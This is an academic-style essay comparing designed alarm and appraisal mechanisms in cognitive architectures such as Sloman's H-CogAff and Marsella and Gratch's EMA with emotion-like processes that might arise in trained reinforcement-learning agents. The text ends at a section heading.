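# Built-in alarm and appraisal mechanisms in cognitive architectures compared with learned deep agents

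## Alarms, appraisals and the two ways of building an agent

An artificial agent is a robot or program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. For decades, researchers have given some agents parts that do jobs emotions seem to do in people. An *alarm mechanism* is a fast, simple process that detects an urgent or abnormal situation and interrupts or modulates slower processes. An *appraisal* is an evaluation of a situation against the agent's goals, including how desirable and how likely an event is, what caused it, and whether the agent can control it. A *dedicated mechanism* is a part that a designer added specifically to do one of these emotion-like jobs.

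Engineers build many newer agents differently, by choosing an objective, such as a game score, and training a neural network until it does well on that objective. They don't design any part of the network to raise an alarm or judge a situation, but the agent may still swerve or change course when something goes wrong. It is an open question how closely the processes behind that behaviour resemble the ones that earlier designers built on purpose.

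### Why an agent needs to interrupt itself

The case for alarms goes back to Herbert Simon, who helped found both artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology. In 1963, the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that programs meant to simulate human thought had no emotions and pursued one goal at a time, while people almost always act on several motives at once. Simon (1967) tried to answer both complaints in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*.

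He assumed that the nervous system works serially and can process only a few items, perhaps seven, in a tenth of a second. A hierarchy of goals steers this processor. "Walk to the 1400 block" calls up "walk the length of a block", which calls up "step with left foot", and every step serves the goal at the top. Such a system can handle several goals by queuing them or giving each a fixed share of the time. It can also combine several criteria into one goal, as when Simon's gentleman wants to eat his dinner in a dinner jacket. Queuing works as long as the goals together need only a small part of the available time and each one comes up well before it becomes critical, as hunger usually does.

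A goal that joins the back of a queue has to wait for the current programs to finish, so it would come too late to deal with a flying stone. Simon therefore set two requirements. A process must check almost continuously for conditions that call for an interruption, either in parallel with the main task or by very rapid switching of a single processor. This process must also be able to set the running program aside, whether the system later resumes it or drops it. Sudden events in the environment, bodily needs that pass a threshold, or memories that arouse anxiety can trigger the interruption. Simon identified this mechanism with emotion, though he conceded in a footnote that the theory probably does not cover being moved by music.

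He also expected interruptions to become rarer with practice. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but a skilled rider rarely does, because a single program for talking while balancing has replaced the old program and its interruptions. This complicates any comparison with trained agents, because an agent that has met the same danger a million times in training may be more like the skilled rider, responding adaptively without any interruption that we could find.

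Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) place Simon among theorists who see emotions as disturbances that accompany interruptions and conflicts among goals. The philosopher Aaron Sloman continued this line of thought and came to define emotional states by the power of an alarm to disturb other processing.

### Judging what has happened

An interrupt draws attention to an event, but how to respond depends on what the event means for whoever it happens to. That meaning is the subject of appraisal theory, which the psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus pioneered in the 1960s.

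Scherer and Moors (2019), in *The Emotion Process*, report what more than 3,000 working adults in different countries said they would feel if they overheard two friends saying unpleasant things about them at a party. Anger was the most common answer (42.8%), followed by sadness (38.3%) and contempt (23.8%), while 14.2% chose good humour and 0.7% chose fear. People could give more than one answer. Appraisal theorists look for the explanation of these differences in how people evaluate the event, such as whether they think the friends meant it, whether they did something to deserve it, and whether they can do anything about it now. Someone who blames the friends and feels able to confront them will probably be angry, while someone who thinks the friendship is beyond repair will be sad. The percentages fit this account but do not test it, because they cover only the emotions and not the judgements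 behind them.

Each such judgement is an *appraisal variable*. *Appraisal theories of emotion*, by Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, describes a core set of these variables, which cover whether an event bears on a person's goals, whether it helps or obstructs them, how certain it is, who or what caused it, and how much control she has. Some theorists add novelty or fairness. The number of variables limits how many emotions a theory can tell apart, so two variables with two values each can account for only four. People who appraise an event in the same way should feel the same emotion, even though emotional responses to the same event vary from person to person.

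Moors and her co-authors hold that appraisal can run on explicit rules, learned associations or unlearned responses to a sensation such as the ground shaking, and that the representations involved may be symbolic or spread across a network. They reject the view, sometimes taken by critics, that appraisal means slow reasoning over symbols. The psychological theory therefore does not rule out an appraisal inside a neural network.

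In *The Architectural Role of Emotion in Cognitive Systems*, Gratch and Marsella argue that appraisal theory also serves as a "requirement specification" for engineers, a list of the judgements that a cognitive system must be able to make. They revive Simon's argument about interrupts but consider it incomplete, because emotion also changes how people think. Angry or happy people tend to reason more shallowly and rely more on stereotypes, while sad people tend to process information more deeply. Their program, EMA, computes appraisal variables from an explicit record of the agent's beliefs, goals and plans.

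### Putting a mechanism in by hand

A *cognitive architecture* is a fixed design of memories, processes and connections meant to support behaviour across many tasks. Two prominent examples are Soar and ACT-R, and *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes the structure they share. Working memory holds the current situation, the agent's goals and whatever else drives its immediate behaviour. Procedural memory holds knowledge of how to act, mostly as rules that test working memory and change it. The architecture selects only one internal action on each cycle, so Simon's bottleneck remains. That action may start a movement or fetch a fact from long-term memory. Each cycle takes about 50 milliseconds in models of human behaviour.

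Learning adds rules and facts to the agent's memories, but it cannot change the modules or the connections between them. Such an agent could learn a rule for dealing with a particular danger, but a person has to add any new module that monitors for danger in general and has its own channel for stopping everything else.

Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, describe built-in mechanisms by the state they read, the trigger that sets them off, the control action they take, the change that follows and the effect on later learning. The designer has to specify each of these. For example, when Soar reaches an impasse, meaning that it cannot settle on an action, the architecture opens a subordinate workspace devoted to that difficulty. The result returns to the main task, and Soar stores it as a new rule so that it need not repeat the search. An engineer can point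 to each of these steps in the design. The same is true of a hand-written alarm, and it is a large part of what makes hand-built mechanisms useful as a standard.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning begins with much less. At each step the agent observes its situation and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the *reward*. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Usually a discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

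Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so many methods also learn a *value function*: an estimate of the future reward that will follow from a state or an action. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, give the update for one well-known method, Q-learning:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

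Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s. The action earns a reward r and leads to a new state s′, where "max" selects the action a′ with the highest estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves. The expression in the outer brackets is the *temporal-difference error*, the difference between the value the agent expected and its revised estimate one step later.

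For example, a robot is rewarded for getting home. The estimated value of walking on down the street is 10, and γ is 0.9. The robot takes a step and receives no reward, but a car has turned into the street, and the best action now has an estimated value of only 2. The revised estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the error is 1.8 − 10 = −8.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for walking on falls from 10 to 9.18. In a deep agent, a neural network produces the estimates, and the error is used to adjust the network's weights, which set the strength of its connections.

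A single camera image does not show whether a car is moving. A *recurrent agent* handles this by carrying an internal state, called the hidden state, from one time step to the next. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, write the update as h(t) = f(h(t−1), o(t)), where h(t) is the new hidden state, h(t−1) is the previous one and o(t) is the current observation. The agent chooses its action based on the hidden state, which can reflect a whole history of observations.

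Some agents also learn a *world model*, which predicts the results of their actions. An agent with a world model can predict the result of stepping into the road before doing it. Model-free agents, which have no world model, rely on policies and values learned directly from experience.

*End-to-end training* adjusts all of a network's weights to improve one overall objective, without assigning roles to its internal parts. Engineers usually train the recurrent memory this way, together with the policy or value function. Wang and his co-authors instead froze the recurrent part at its random starting weights and trained only the rest, which cut the number of trainable parameters by between 47% and 70%. The agents could still recall information over hundreds of steps, and they did about as well as fully trained agents on most tasks and modestly worse on a few. A hidden state can therefore hold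 information about a past danger even if training never shaped the memory, so finding such information inside an agent is weak evidence that the agent has learned anything like an alarm.

### One robot, built twice

Aapo Hyvärinen explains Simon's theory with an example in the book chapter *Emotions and desires as interrupts*. A person or a robot is walking home along a familiar street, planning dinner, when a car suddenly speeds towards them. To survive, the walker has to detect the danger, stop planning dinner and following the route, and concentrate entirely on getting out of the way.

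A designer can program this behaviour directly. A detector estimates how soon any approaching object will arrive. If that time is under, say, two seconds, an interrupt halts the route planner and starts a stored routine for jumping aside. The planner resumes once the road is clear. The designer also has to choose the threshold, and no single threshold is best in every situation. Hyvärinen compares this to a burglar alarm, which will go off every night if it is rewarded only for catching burglars and will never ring if false alarms are punished heavily enough.

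An engineer who trains the robot writes none of this. She might give it 1 point for reaching home and take away 100 if a car hits it, and those two numbers implicitly set the trade-off over false alarms. Hyvärinen argues that self-preservation is hard to learn from reward, because an agent finds out that a situation is lethal only when it is too late. That is a good reason for the response to be built in, whether by evolution or by a programmer. The argument is weaker for a robot trained in a simulator, where a car can hit it as many times as the training requires.

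Suppose both robots jump aside equally well. The trained one could produce the same jump and earn the same reward in either of two ways. It might contain something very like the designer's alarm, a signal that appears when danger does and interrupts the walk home. Or it might have a single policy in which a car growing rapidly in view leads to a sideways step just as a bend in the road leads to a turn, with no task set aside or resumed.

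Engineers can combine the two approaches. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), which itself proposes a modular design, describes a gradual move away from the end-to-end systems that the autonomous-vehicle industry adopted early on. Most research on emotion in reinforcement learning also combines the two. Moerland and his co-authors reviewed 52 papers and warned that agents in this field do not "learn" their emotions. Researchers attach an emotion model to quantities that the learning algorithm already computes, such as values. Such work can show that an added emotion signal helps an agent learn, but it cannot show that training alone would have produced one.

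Could a trained agent meet the standard set by hand-built alarms and appraisals, even though nobody designed it to? We can investigate this if we define alarms and appraisals by what triggers them, what they change elsewhere in the agent, and how long their effects last. If an alarm is instead whatever a designer labelled as one, the answer is no by definition.

The question concerns function. Psychologists have no agreed definition of emotion, and Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues (2013) cite a count of 150 theories in *Computational Modeling of Emotion*. They treat an artificial agent as having emotions if it has internal states that play causal roles like those of human emotions, but they do not claim that existing machines consciously experience anything. Simon made a similar distinction in 1967. He wrote that an interrupting stimulus replaces a person's current goals, arouses the body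 and produces feelings, but he dealt almost entirely with the replacement of goals. Even if a trained agent matched a hand-built alarm in every functional respect, whether it felt anything would still be an open question.

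## Sloman's view: emotions arise from alarms and need no emotion module

The simplest way to give the robot on the street an emotion would be to add a component called "fear". It would test for danger, raise a variable named "frightened", and make the robot jump aside when the variable got high enough. Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, calls such designs shallow because the impressive name refers only to a simple rule connecting input to output. He wrote one himself, a teaching program whose simulated robots can be glum, surprised, neutral or happy. He doesn't mind such programs in classrooms or games, but he objects when researchers offer them as models of emotion.

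Sloman proposes starting with the architecture of the whole agent, working out what states its mechanisms can get into, and only then deciding which of those states to call emotions. He doubts that starting from the word "emotion" will work, because people use it inconsistently. Some theorists count surprise as an emotion, while others consider it only a failed expectation. People who call love an emotion will also say that they love their families but are not feeling emotional. Sloman compares theorists of emotion to the blind men who disagreed about the elephant because each was holding a different part.

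### Nine boxes and some alarms

Sloman's group at the University of Birmingham called its general scheme *CogAff*, after its Cognition and Affect project. The scheme divides an agent into perception, central processing and action, a division Sloman took from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson. It also divides the agent into three layers of processing, which Sloman believes evolved at different times.

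*Reactive* processes are the oldest. They respond immediately when they detect some state inside or outside the agent. Because a response can be internal and trigger further responses, a purely reactive creature may still do complicated things. Termites, which build nests with air conditioning and nursery chambers, appear to use only reactive processes. *Deliberative* processes handle "what if" questions by constructing possible futures, comparing them and selecting one. This requires a reusable short-term memory and some stored generalisations about how the world works. *Meta-management* monitors, evaluates and partly controls the agent's own processing. Someone uses it when she notices that she keeps going over the same decision and makes herself stop. The name comes from Luc Beaudoin, who worked out some of its requirements in his doctoral thesis at Birmingham.

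Crossing the two divisions gives nine boxes. The walk home from the previous section can supply an example for each:

| | Perception | Central processing | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta-management** | Seeing that the driver looks frightened | Noticing that thoughts of dinner have crowded out the traffic | Keeping up a calm manner in front of a child |
| **Deliberative** | Seeing a gap in the traffic as wide enough to cross | Comparing two routes home | Carrying out the chosen detour |
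| **Reactive** | Registering a shape that is growing fast | Connecting that shape with an escape response | Contracting the leg muscles |

Perception and action have layers because each central layer uses them differently. In one of Sloman's examples, seeing a bridge as "rickety" helps an agent that can consider whether to cross it, but that description is useless to a simple reflex. All nine boxes can be active at once, any box can send information to any other, and no layer is in complete control. For instance, a goal formed in the top layer can redirect the eyes.

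CogAff is a schema, so a particular agent need not fill every box. A fairly sophisticated insect might have only the bottom row and an alarm. Sloman conjectures that adult humans have a version called *H-CogAff*, with all three layers, long-term memory, mechanisms that generate new motives, and "personae". Personae are culturally learned styles of behaviour that a change of context can switch on, as when a bully turns servile.

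The alarms run across this grid. Deliberation is slow, and a walker in danger who stops to compare jumping left with jumping right will run out of time. An alarm mechanism takes inputs from many parts of the agent, detects patterns that signal trouble, and sends control signals back to many parts, so it can redirect the whole system quickly. Because it must act fast, it can do little reasoning. Sloman calls alarms stupid and expects them to make mistakes, although training can improve them.

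H-CogAff has an *attention filter* that protects deliberation from new motives and other distractions, because an agent that gave way to every interruption would never finish a plan. The filter's threshold varies and should be high when the current task is urgent or intricate. An alarm or a very intense sensation may still get through.

Sloman's diagrams show the alarms as a separate block, but he says they could equally well be treated as part of the reactive layer. For humans he suggests several candidates, including spinal reflexes, the brainstem and the limbic system. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, adds that alarm systems differ in where their inputs come from, where their outputs go and what kinds of decision they take, and that different systems can produce different sorts of emotion. An investigator looking for a single alarm in a trained network might therefore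 find nothing, even if the network had several partial alarms with different jobs. On Sloman's account, fear would be a state of the agent in which one of these alarms was disturbing something else, so none of the alarms would itself be an emotion module.

### Defining an emotional state

Sloman, Ron Chrisley and Matthias Scheutz (2003) turned this idea into a definition in *The Architectural Basis of Affective States and Processes*. They propose that an organism or machine is in an emotional state if a part of it whose function is to detect and respond to abnormal states has detected something and is interrupting, preventing, disturbing or modulating other processes. It is also in an emotional state if that part is disposed to do so but a filter or priority mechanism holds it back. In both cases, the other processes must be ones that began, or would have begun, independently of the detection.

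A computer copying photographs to a removable disk provides a simple test of the definition. During the copying, a small "watch dog" program does nothing except check whether anyone has pressed the eject button. When somebody presses it, the watch dog halts the copying, makes the computer update the disk's index, and releases the disk.

The first clause concerns *function*. The watch dog's function is to detect an unexpected request and respond to it. A loose cable could stop the copying just as abruptly, but its effect would not count, because a cable is not there to respond to abnormal states. In animals, evolution supplies the function. Training could arguably do the same for part of a network, since it also keeps what has worked.

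The part must also have detected something. A watch dog that is running but has found nothing does not put the computer in an emotional state, however sensitive it is. The detection presumably doesn't have to be correct, because a person who mistakes a shadow for a car is still frightened.

The detection must then *disturb* some process, though not necessarily stop it. If the watch dog only slowed the copying to free the processor for other work, that would count as modulation.

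The disturbed process must also have an *independent* origin. The copying started because someone wanted copies of the photographs, and it would have continued if nobody had pressed the button. Suppose instead that the copying program checked the button after every photograph and stopped if someone had pressed it. The behaviour would look much the same, but the program would only be following its own routine. This requirement is likely to be the hardest for a trained agent with a single policy to meet.

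In the remaining, *dispositional* case, someone presses the button while the computer is halfway through writing a file, but the operating system blocks all interruptions until the file is complete. The watch dog has detected the request and would halt the writing at once if the block were lifted. By the definition, the computer is already in the relevant state, although the writing has not yet been interrupted.

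The dispositional clause matters more for people than for a disk, because people spend much of their time in states that could interrupt their thoughts but are not doing so. Sloman points out that grief, jealousy and the desire for revenge can last for months or years while rarely showing. They surface when something reminds the person of them or when competing demands on attention die down. If only actual interruptions counted, a widow's grief would end every time she concentrated on her tax return and begin again when she put it away. Undisturbed behaviour therefore does not rule out an emotional state, and an investigator testing for one would have to lower the filter or lighten the load to see whether an interruption followed.

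### What each layer adds to fear

The neurologist Antonio Damasio and the computer scientist Rosalind Picard distinguish primary from secondary emotions. Sloman relates their distinction to his layers and adds a tertiary class.

*Primary emotions* need only the reactive layer and an alarm. When sensory input matches a pattern, the alarm redirects whatever the agent is doing. Being startled is the standard example. Dean Petters, in a chapter of Wyatt, Petters and Hogg's *From Animals to Robots and Back* (2014), connects these emotions with the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's account of fear in rats and humans. In his account, a fast route runs from the sensory thalamus straight to the amygdala but carries only a crude representation of the threat. A slower route passes through the cortex, which identifies the object. The fast route can take control first, so a person can start responding to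 a danger before knowing what it is.

*Secondary emotions*, such as apprehension and relief, require deliberation. A thought about what may happen or might have happened triggers them, and they interrupt deliberative processing.

*Tertiary emotions* disturb meta-management and characteristically involve a partial loss of control over one's own attention. Sloman's examples are infatuation, humiliation and thrilled anticipation of a future event. Because an agent without meta-management has no such control to lose, he concludes that newborn babies probably cannot have these emotions, and neither can people who have lost the capacity for meta-management through brain damage.

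People use the word "afraid" for states that depend on different mechanisms. A walker who flinches at a car horn uses only reactive machinery, as does a fly that dodges a hand, whether or not we call the fly afraid. Freezing in terror requires an alarm that can halt everything at once, but it still needs nothing above the reactive layer. A walker who looks at an empty road and worries that a car may come round the bend needs deliberation, because what she fears has not happened. So does someone who is nervous about a risky plan. If the worry keeps returning despite her efforts to think about dinner, her meta-management is failing to control her attention. If she suppresses the worry while she crosses the road, she is afraid only in the dispositional sense until she reaches the other side.

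A single emotional episode can involve several layers at once. Sloman observes that a person and a rabbit in the path of a wildebeest stampede may both be frightened, but the person's fear can have complexities that the rabbit's cannot, such as imagining what the hooves will do or who will look after the children. Sloman himself calls the threefold division somewhat superficial. It leaves out how an emotion develops over time, so it does not separate a flash of embarrassment from a humiliation that gradually affects someone's whole life.

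This division means that we cannot identify the type of fear from behaviour. An automatic escape reaction can look exactly like the escape of an animal that understood the threat and decided to run. Sloman goes further and argues that no amount of external observation can show what architecture an animal or machine has, because infinitely many designs, including some with no intelligible structure, could produce the same lifetime of behaviour. He compares working out the architecture to decompiling large, old software without its documentation, and expects it to be just as hard for someone who can look inside.

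Sloman calls a system deliberative only if it can represent and compare plans of several steps, using structures whose parts combine to give the meaning of the whole. Some researchers use the word more broadly, for any system that can weigh two actions and pick one. Sloman calls a neural network in which activations compete until one dominates only "proto-deliberative". He accepts that evolution or training could give such a system some behaviour that a deliberative agent would also reach, though the deliberative agent would do so more creatively and with far less storage.

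In 2001 Sloman guessed that a purely reactive system with human abilities would need a brain too large for the physical universe. If so, any agent that behaved flexibly enough would have to contain something more than reactions. But the guess depends on a reactive system having to store its responses more or less case by case. Trained networks generalise between cases, sometimes very well, so impressive behaviour from a network of ordinary size does not show that it has learned to deliberate in Sloman's sense. To show that, someone would have to find plans inside the network.

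### Why robots will have emotions, and whether they need them

Sloman's best-known claim about machines predates the definition by more than twenty years. In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) argue that emotions come from interactions among motives, beliefs and percepts. When something fulfils or violates one motive, or triggers a mechanism that generates a new one, the result can disturb processes that other motives had produced. To understand emotions, one therefore has to study the mind's overall architecture.

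The argument builds on Simon's claim that an agent with several motives and limited processing power needs a fast mechanism for interrupting itself. Because the mechanism is fast, it will be fairly crude and will sometimes disturb other processes. When it does, the robot will be in an emotional state, even though no one designed it to have emotions.

Sloman's argument does not imply that the disturbance benefits the robot. In *Emotions*, a 1990 newsgroup post, he wrote that the mechanisms such an agent needs are "INCIDENTALLY" capable of generating emotional states. Many readers understood him differently. *Analysis of a model of emotions*, for example, cites the 1981 paper among works claiming that a machine with limited power and knowledge would have to be emotional to survive. By 2004 Sloman was complaining that "wishful thinkers" had misread the paper as saying that intelligence requires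 emotions. He replied that even if a mechanism is necessary for intelligence and has emotional states as a side effect, it does not follow that those states are necessary too.

Sloman is right that even if every intelligent robot will have emotions, it doesn't follow that a robot needs them to be intelligent. But a hurried reader could easily draw that conclusion from the original wording. Petters quotes the 1981 prediction that any intelligent system with multiple motives and limited powers is "very likely" to have emotions. In the more cautious 2004 restatement, the mechanisms inevitably produce the *possibility* of emotional states. This version is also easier to defend, because a robot might have an alarm that could disrupt its planning but operate in an environment so quiet that this never happens.

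Sloman makes the same complaint about Damasio's much more famous argument that intelligence requires emotion. Damasio based this conclusion on patients with frontal lobe damage who had lost certain emotional responses along with the ability to manage their lives. Sloman compares them to a computer whose operating system runs many programs at once. Under a heavy load, the system can start "thrashing", spending more time moving data in and out of memory than doing any work. Damage that restricted the computer to one program at a time would end both the thrashing and the useful multitasking, but nobody would conclude that a good operating system needs to thrash. Similarly, the patients' injuries may have destroyed a mechanism for controlling attention that both tertiary emotions and sensible planning depend on.

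This shows that Damasio's inference is invalid, but his conclusion could still be true. Sloman replies to the conclusion separately, and his answer depends on what "emotion" means. If the word covers every goal and preference, intelligent action does require emotion, since an agent with no preferences has no reason to do one thing rather than another. If it covers only states in which one subsystem disrupts another, the claim is false, because disruption often interferes with sensible decisions. He still considers some emotions useful or valuable, such as aggression in defence of a nest and the joy of discovery.

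On this view, an agent could become more capable and less emotional at the same time. More memory and faster processors reduce thrashing, and if the slower parts of a mind were faster and better informed, stupid alarm mechanisms would not need to override them. Adults also learn to avoid emotions, which often benefits the people around them. A trained agent that never shows signs of disruption may therefore lack the mechanisms Sloman describes, or may have enough resources that they seldom cause trouble.

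In his 1990 post, Sloman added that *feeling* an emotion requires additional self-monitoring mechanisms, and that the full range of human feelings, including nausea, would require a body like ours or a simulation of one. But he accepted that a more or less disembodied intelligence with the right architecture could be excited at the prospect of a deep mathematical discovery and sorrowful when it didn't work out.

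### Grief, and how much of it anyone built

Grief is the hardest case that the Birmingham group tried to explain in detail. In *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996) set out to explain mental phenomena by designing systems, on paper or as working programs, that could produce them. Their central concept is *perturbance*, a partial or total loss of control of attention. Sloman later called perturbances tertiary emotions.

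In Petters's summary, the reactive part of H-CogAff contains many small mechanisms that run in parallel, each of which detects its own conditions. When those conditions occur, the mechanism creates or activates a *motivator*, a state that inclines the agent towards some goal. If the motivator gets past the attention filter, the deliberative and meta-management layers can evaluate it, rank it against others, and plan for it or postpone it. Motivators that prove useful gain influence, and the rest lose it. The effects of a major motivator, such as attachment to someone, spread over the years into a person's plans, habits, preferences, expectations and reflexes, and into the mechanisms that generate further motives.

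When the loved one dies, the belief that they are gone may form in a moment, but nothing can dismantle all those scattered traces so quickly. The mourner still takes two cups out of the cupboard in the morning. Almost any reminder sets off some internal reaction, and many of these reactions are strong enough to pass the filter, so her thoughts keep returning to the dead person even when she is trying hard to think about something else. The account contains no special mechanism for grief, only parts that were already doing ordinary work before the death.

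In his *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*, the philosopher Dan Lloyd describes puzzling over his reply while his one-year-old daughter opened and closed a cabinet door. He thought how terrible it would be to lose someone he loved, felt a pang of love for her, and could think no further about the paper. Love interrupted him even though he had lost no one, which suggests that perturbance covers a good deal more than grief.

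In a commentary, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Maria Miceli (1996) criticised the notions of perturbance and self-control. They also argued that the theory reduces grief to a need for cognitive reorganisation and so neglects its other possible affective and motivational functions. This second objection seems strong, because a mourner's scattered plans and habits explain why she cannot stop thinking about her husband better than they explain why the thoughts hurt or why she might not want them to stop.

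A computer program could have tested some of this, but the group built much less than it designed. Sloman admitted in 2001 that a system with everything in CogAff or H-CogAff was still a long way off. Petters reported in 2014 that nobody had implemented all of H-CogAff, although Ian Wright in 1997 and Petters himself in 2006 had built working versions of parts of it. Wright and Sloman called one such program, MINDER1, only a "protoemotional" agent. Petters's chapter extends the theory to six ways of losing control, with cases ranging from momentary fear through murderous rage to self-deception, and suggests how each could arise within H-CogAff.

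The abstract of *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* disclaims any suggestion that the architecture is part of the causal structure of the human mind, and calls it an early stage in a search for something deeper. Beaudoin, who writes online as luccogzest, also says in *More about the significance of mental perturbance* that he does not credit the concept of perturbance with the rigour or maturity of Newton's laws.

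Sloman defends this kind of work by arguing that much of science concerns what *can* happen, and that a single example is enough to prove that something can. That seems right, and it sets a lower standard than a psychologist would apply to a theory of human grief, but it still requires an actual example. A working program that loses control of its attention, with no component written to make it do so, would prove that perturbance can arise as a side effect. A diagram of such a program makes the claim plausible at most. As a standard for trained agents, H-CogAff is therefore useful mainly as a specification of what would have to interrupt what, because it does not supply a full working system whose behaviour or inner workings one could compare with a network's.

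### Can an overloaded computer be emotional?

Many operating systems monitor memory use and suspend or shut down programs when it gets dangerously high, to keep the machine running. The monitor's function is to detect an abnormal state, and when it detects one, it interrupts processes that were started for other reasons. By the definition of Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz, the computer then seems to be in an emotional state, as does the computer with the watch dog and the disk. Most people would take this as proof that the definition is too broad.

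Sloman thinks the everyday use of "emotion" is too confused to settle where emotions begin. People already disagree, for example, about whether a fly that escapes a swatting hand feels fear or relief. He proposes instead that a theory describe precisely the states that each kind of architecture makes possible. Whether a particular machine is in one of those states is then a question of fact, he argues, whatever we call the state. The overloaded computer resembles a startled animal in that a fast process overrides slower ones. But it cannot be apprehensive about running out of memory next week unless it can represent next week, and it cannot be obsessed with its memory problems unless it has some control over its attention that it could lose. Sloman wrote in 2001 that existing AI systems did not really want anything or care whether they succeeded.

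This answer is reasonable for someone who wants a theory of architectures, and it is better than adding a clause to the definition that excludes computers. But Sloman himself objects to applying "emotion" to every goal and preference, because claims about emotion then become trivial, and a definition that includes memory monitors is open to a milder version of the same objection. If a trained agent met the definition, that alone might only put it in the same category as a disk drive. We would learn more by finding out which of the agent's processes the alarm could disturb, and whether the agent had any control over its own attention that an alarm could take away.

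## Marsella and Gratch's view: appraisal reads an explicit model of the situation

An alarm can stop a pedestrian in the road without any record of what an oncoming car might do to her, who would be at fault, or whether she can get out of the way. Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch, computer scientists at the University of Southern California, think that emotions depend on such a record. *EMA* (Marsella and Gratch, 2009) presents a program that keeps an explicit model of its agent's situation. Fast, simple rules evaluate each part of the model whenever it changes, and these evaluations guide what the agent does next.

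EMA is short for "Emotion and Adaptation", the title of a 1991 book by Richard Lazarus. Psychologists disagree about whether appraisal causes an emotion, forms part of it, or explains a bodily reaction afterwards. Marsella and Gratch take it to be the cause. Their program has no body, and they do not try to model bodily processes.

### A model that planning and emotion share

Marsella and Gratch built EMA on Soar, so it takes one deliberate step at a time while simpler rules run in parallel. It maintains a *causal interpretation* in Soar's working memory, which contains a history of past events, a description of the present and possible future actions. Perception, planning and language understanding write their results into this shared workspace and use each other's.

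The model represents the present as propositions, such as "the umbrella is raised", which the agent believes to be true or false. Actions lead from one state of the world to another. In Marsella and Gratch's most detailed example, an actor with an umbrella can hit a bird that is flying at her. The preconditions for this action, STRIKE, are that the umbrella is up and the bird is far enough away for her to swing. STRIKE has an 80% chance of stopping the bird.

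*Causal links* show which actions make others possible. Raising the umbrella is linked to STRIKE because it supplies one of STRIKE's preconditions. *Threats* show which actions would prevent others. STRIKE threatens the bird's ATTACK, which can only happen while the bird is approaching. The causal interpretation also records who would perform each action and whether they intend to. Any state can have a utility, a number measuring how much an agent wants or dislikes it. An agent can have beliefs about other agents' utilities as well as its own.

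Gratch and Marsella (2004), in *Technical Details of a Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion*, give the rules for calculating probabilities. For an action that has not yet begun:

P(effect) = P(effect, if the action happens) × P(the agent intends the action) × P(precondition 1) × P(precondition 2) × …

If the actor fully intends to strike, the umbrella is up and the bird is in range, her chance of stopping it is 0.8 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.8. If her chance of getting the bird in range is only 0.5, the result falls to 0.4. Gratch and Marsella multiply the probabilities because they assume, as a first approximation, that the preconditions are independent.

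Nobody wants an umbrella in the air for its own sake, but it matters to someone who needs it to avoid injury. EMA calculates this borrowed value, the *extrinsic utility* of a subgoal s, by adding up the following quantity for every goal g that s serves:

U(g) × P(g)/P(s) × (1 − R(s))

U(g) is the utility of the goal, and P(g)/P(s) is the chance of reaching it once s is in place. R(s) is the chance that the agent could still achieve s if its present plan failed. Suppose a goal is worth 100 and the agent has an 80% chance of reaching it once s is in place. If there is no other way to achieve s, s is worth 80. If a fallback has a 90% chance of achieving s, s is worth only 8. Similarly, missing a train is upsetting mainly when there isn't another one soon.

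### From the model to an emotion

Each significant proposition in the causal interpretation gets its own set of appraisal variables, which Marsella and Gratch call an *appraisal frame*. Soar rules compute the variables in parallel and withdraw a result as soon as the facts behind it change.

| Appraisal variable | How EMA computes it |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Checks whether the proposition has utility for some agent, or could help to cause or prevent something that does |
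| Perspective | Selects whose utilities to use, since an agent can also appraise an event from someone else's point of view |
| Desirability | Takes the utility of the proposition, including its extrinsic utility |
| Likelihood | Gives 1 or 0 for the past and present, and the calculated probability for the future |
| Expectedness | Gives a low value if no known action could have produced the change |
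| Causal attribution | Finds who performed the action, and may allow for intention, foresight and coercion |
| Controllability | Looks for an action by the agent that could bring about or block the outcome |
| Changeability | Looks for something outside the agent's control that could reverse the outcome |

A second set of rules turns patterns of these variables into emotions:

| Emotion | Pattern |
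|---|---|
| Surprise | Low expectedness |
| Hope | Desirable and not certain |
| Joy | Desirable and certain |
| Fear | Undesirable and not certain |
| Sadness | Undesirable and certain |
| Anger | Undesirable, someone else is responsible, and control is not low |
| Guilt | Undesirable for someone else, and the agent is responsible |

*A Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion* (Gratch and Marsella, 2004) defines the intensity of an emotion as the absolute value of desirability × likelihood. An injury with a utility of −80 and a probability of 0.5 therefore produces fear with an intensity of 40. For guilt, the formula uses desirability to the other person.

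EMA uses the names of emotions mainly to help choose the agent's facial expression, while the appraisal variables determine how the agent copes. Sloman's complaint about programs with a variable called "frightened" therefore has less force here. If someone deleted the word "fear" from EMA, the agent's face and mood would change, but a serious threat combined with low control would still make it run away.

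Mood depends on the labels because EMA adds up the intensities of all the frames that share one. A squashing function converts each total to a number between 0 and 1, which EMA adds to the intensity of every frame with that label. The agent then responds to the strongest of the frames that its latest mental step has touched. If an event gives equal grounds for hope and fear, an agent in a fearful mood will respond to the fear. However, mood seems able to change the response only when the strongest frames are almost equally intense. In the 2004 version, utilities run from −100 to 100, so an emotion can have an intensity of 100 while mood adds at most 1.

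### Changing the world or changing one's mind

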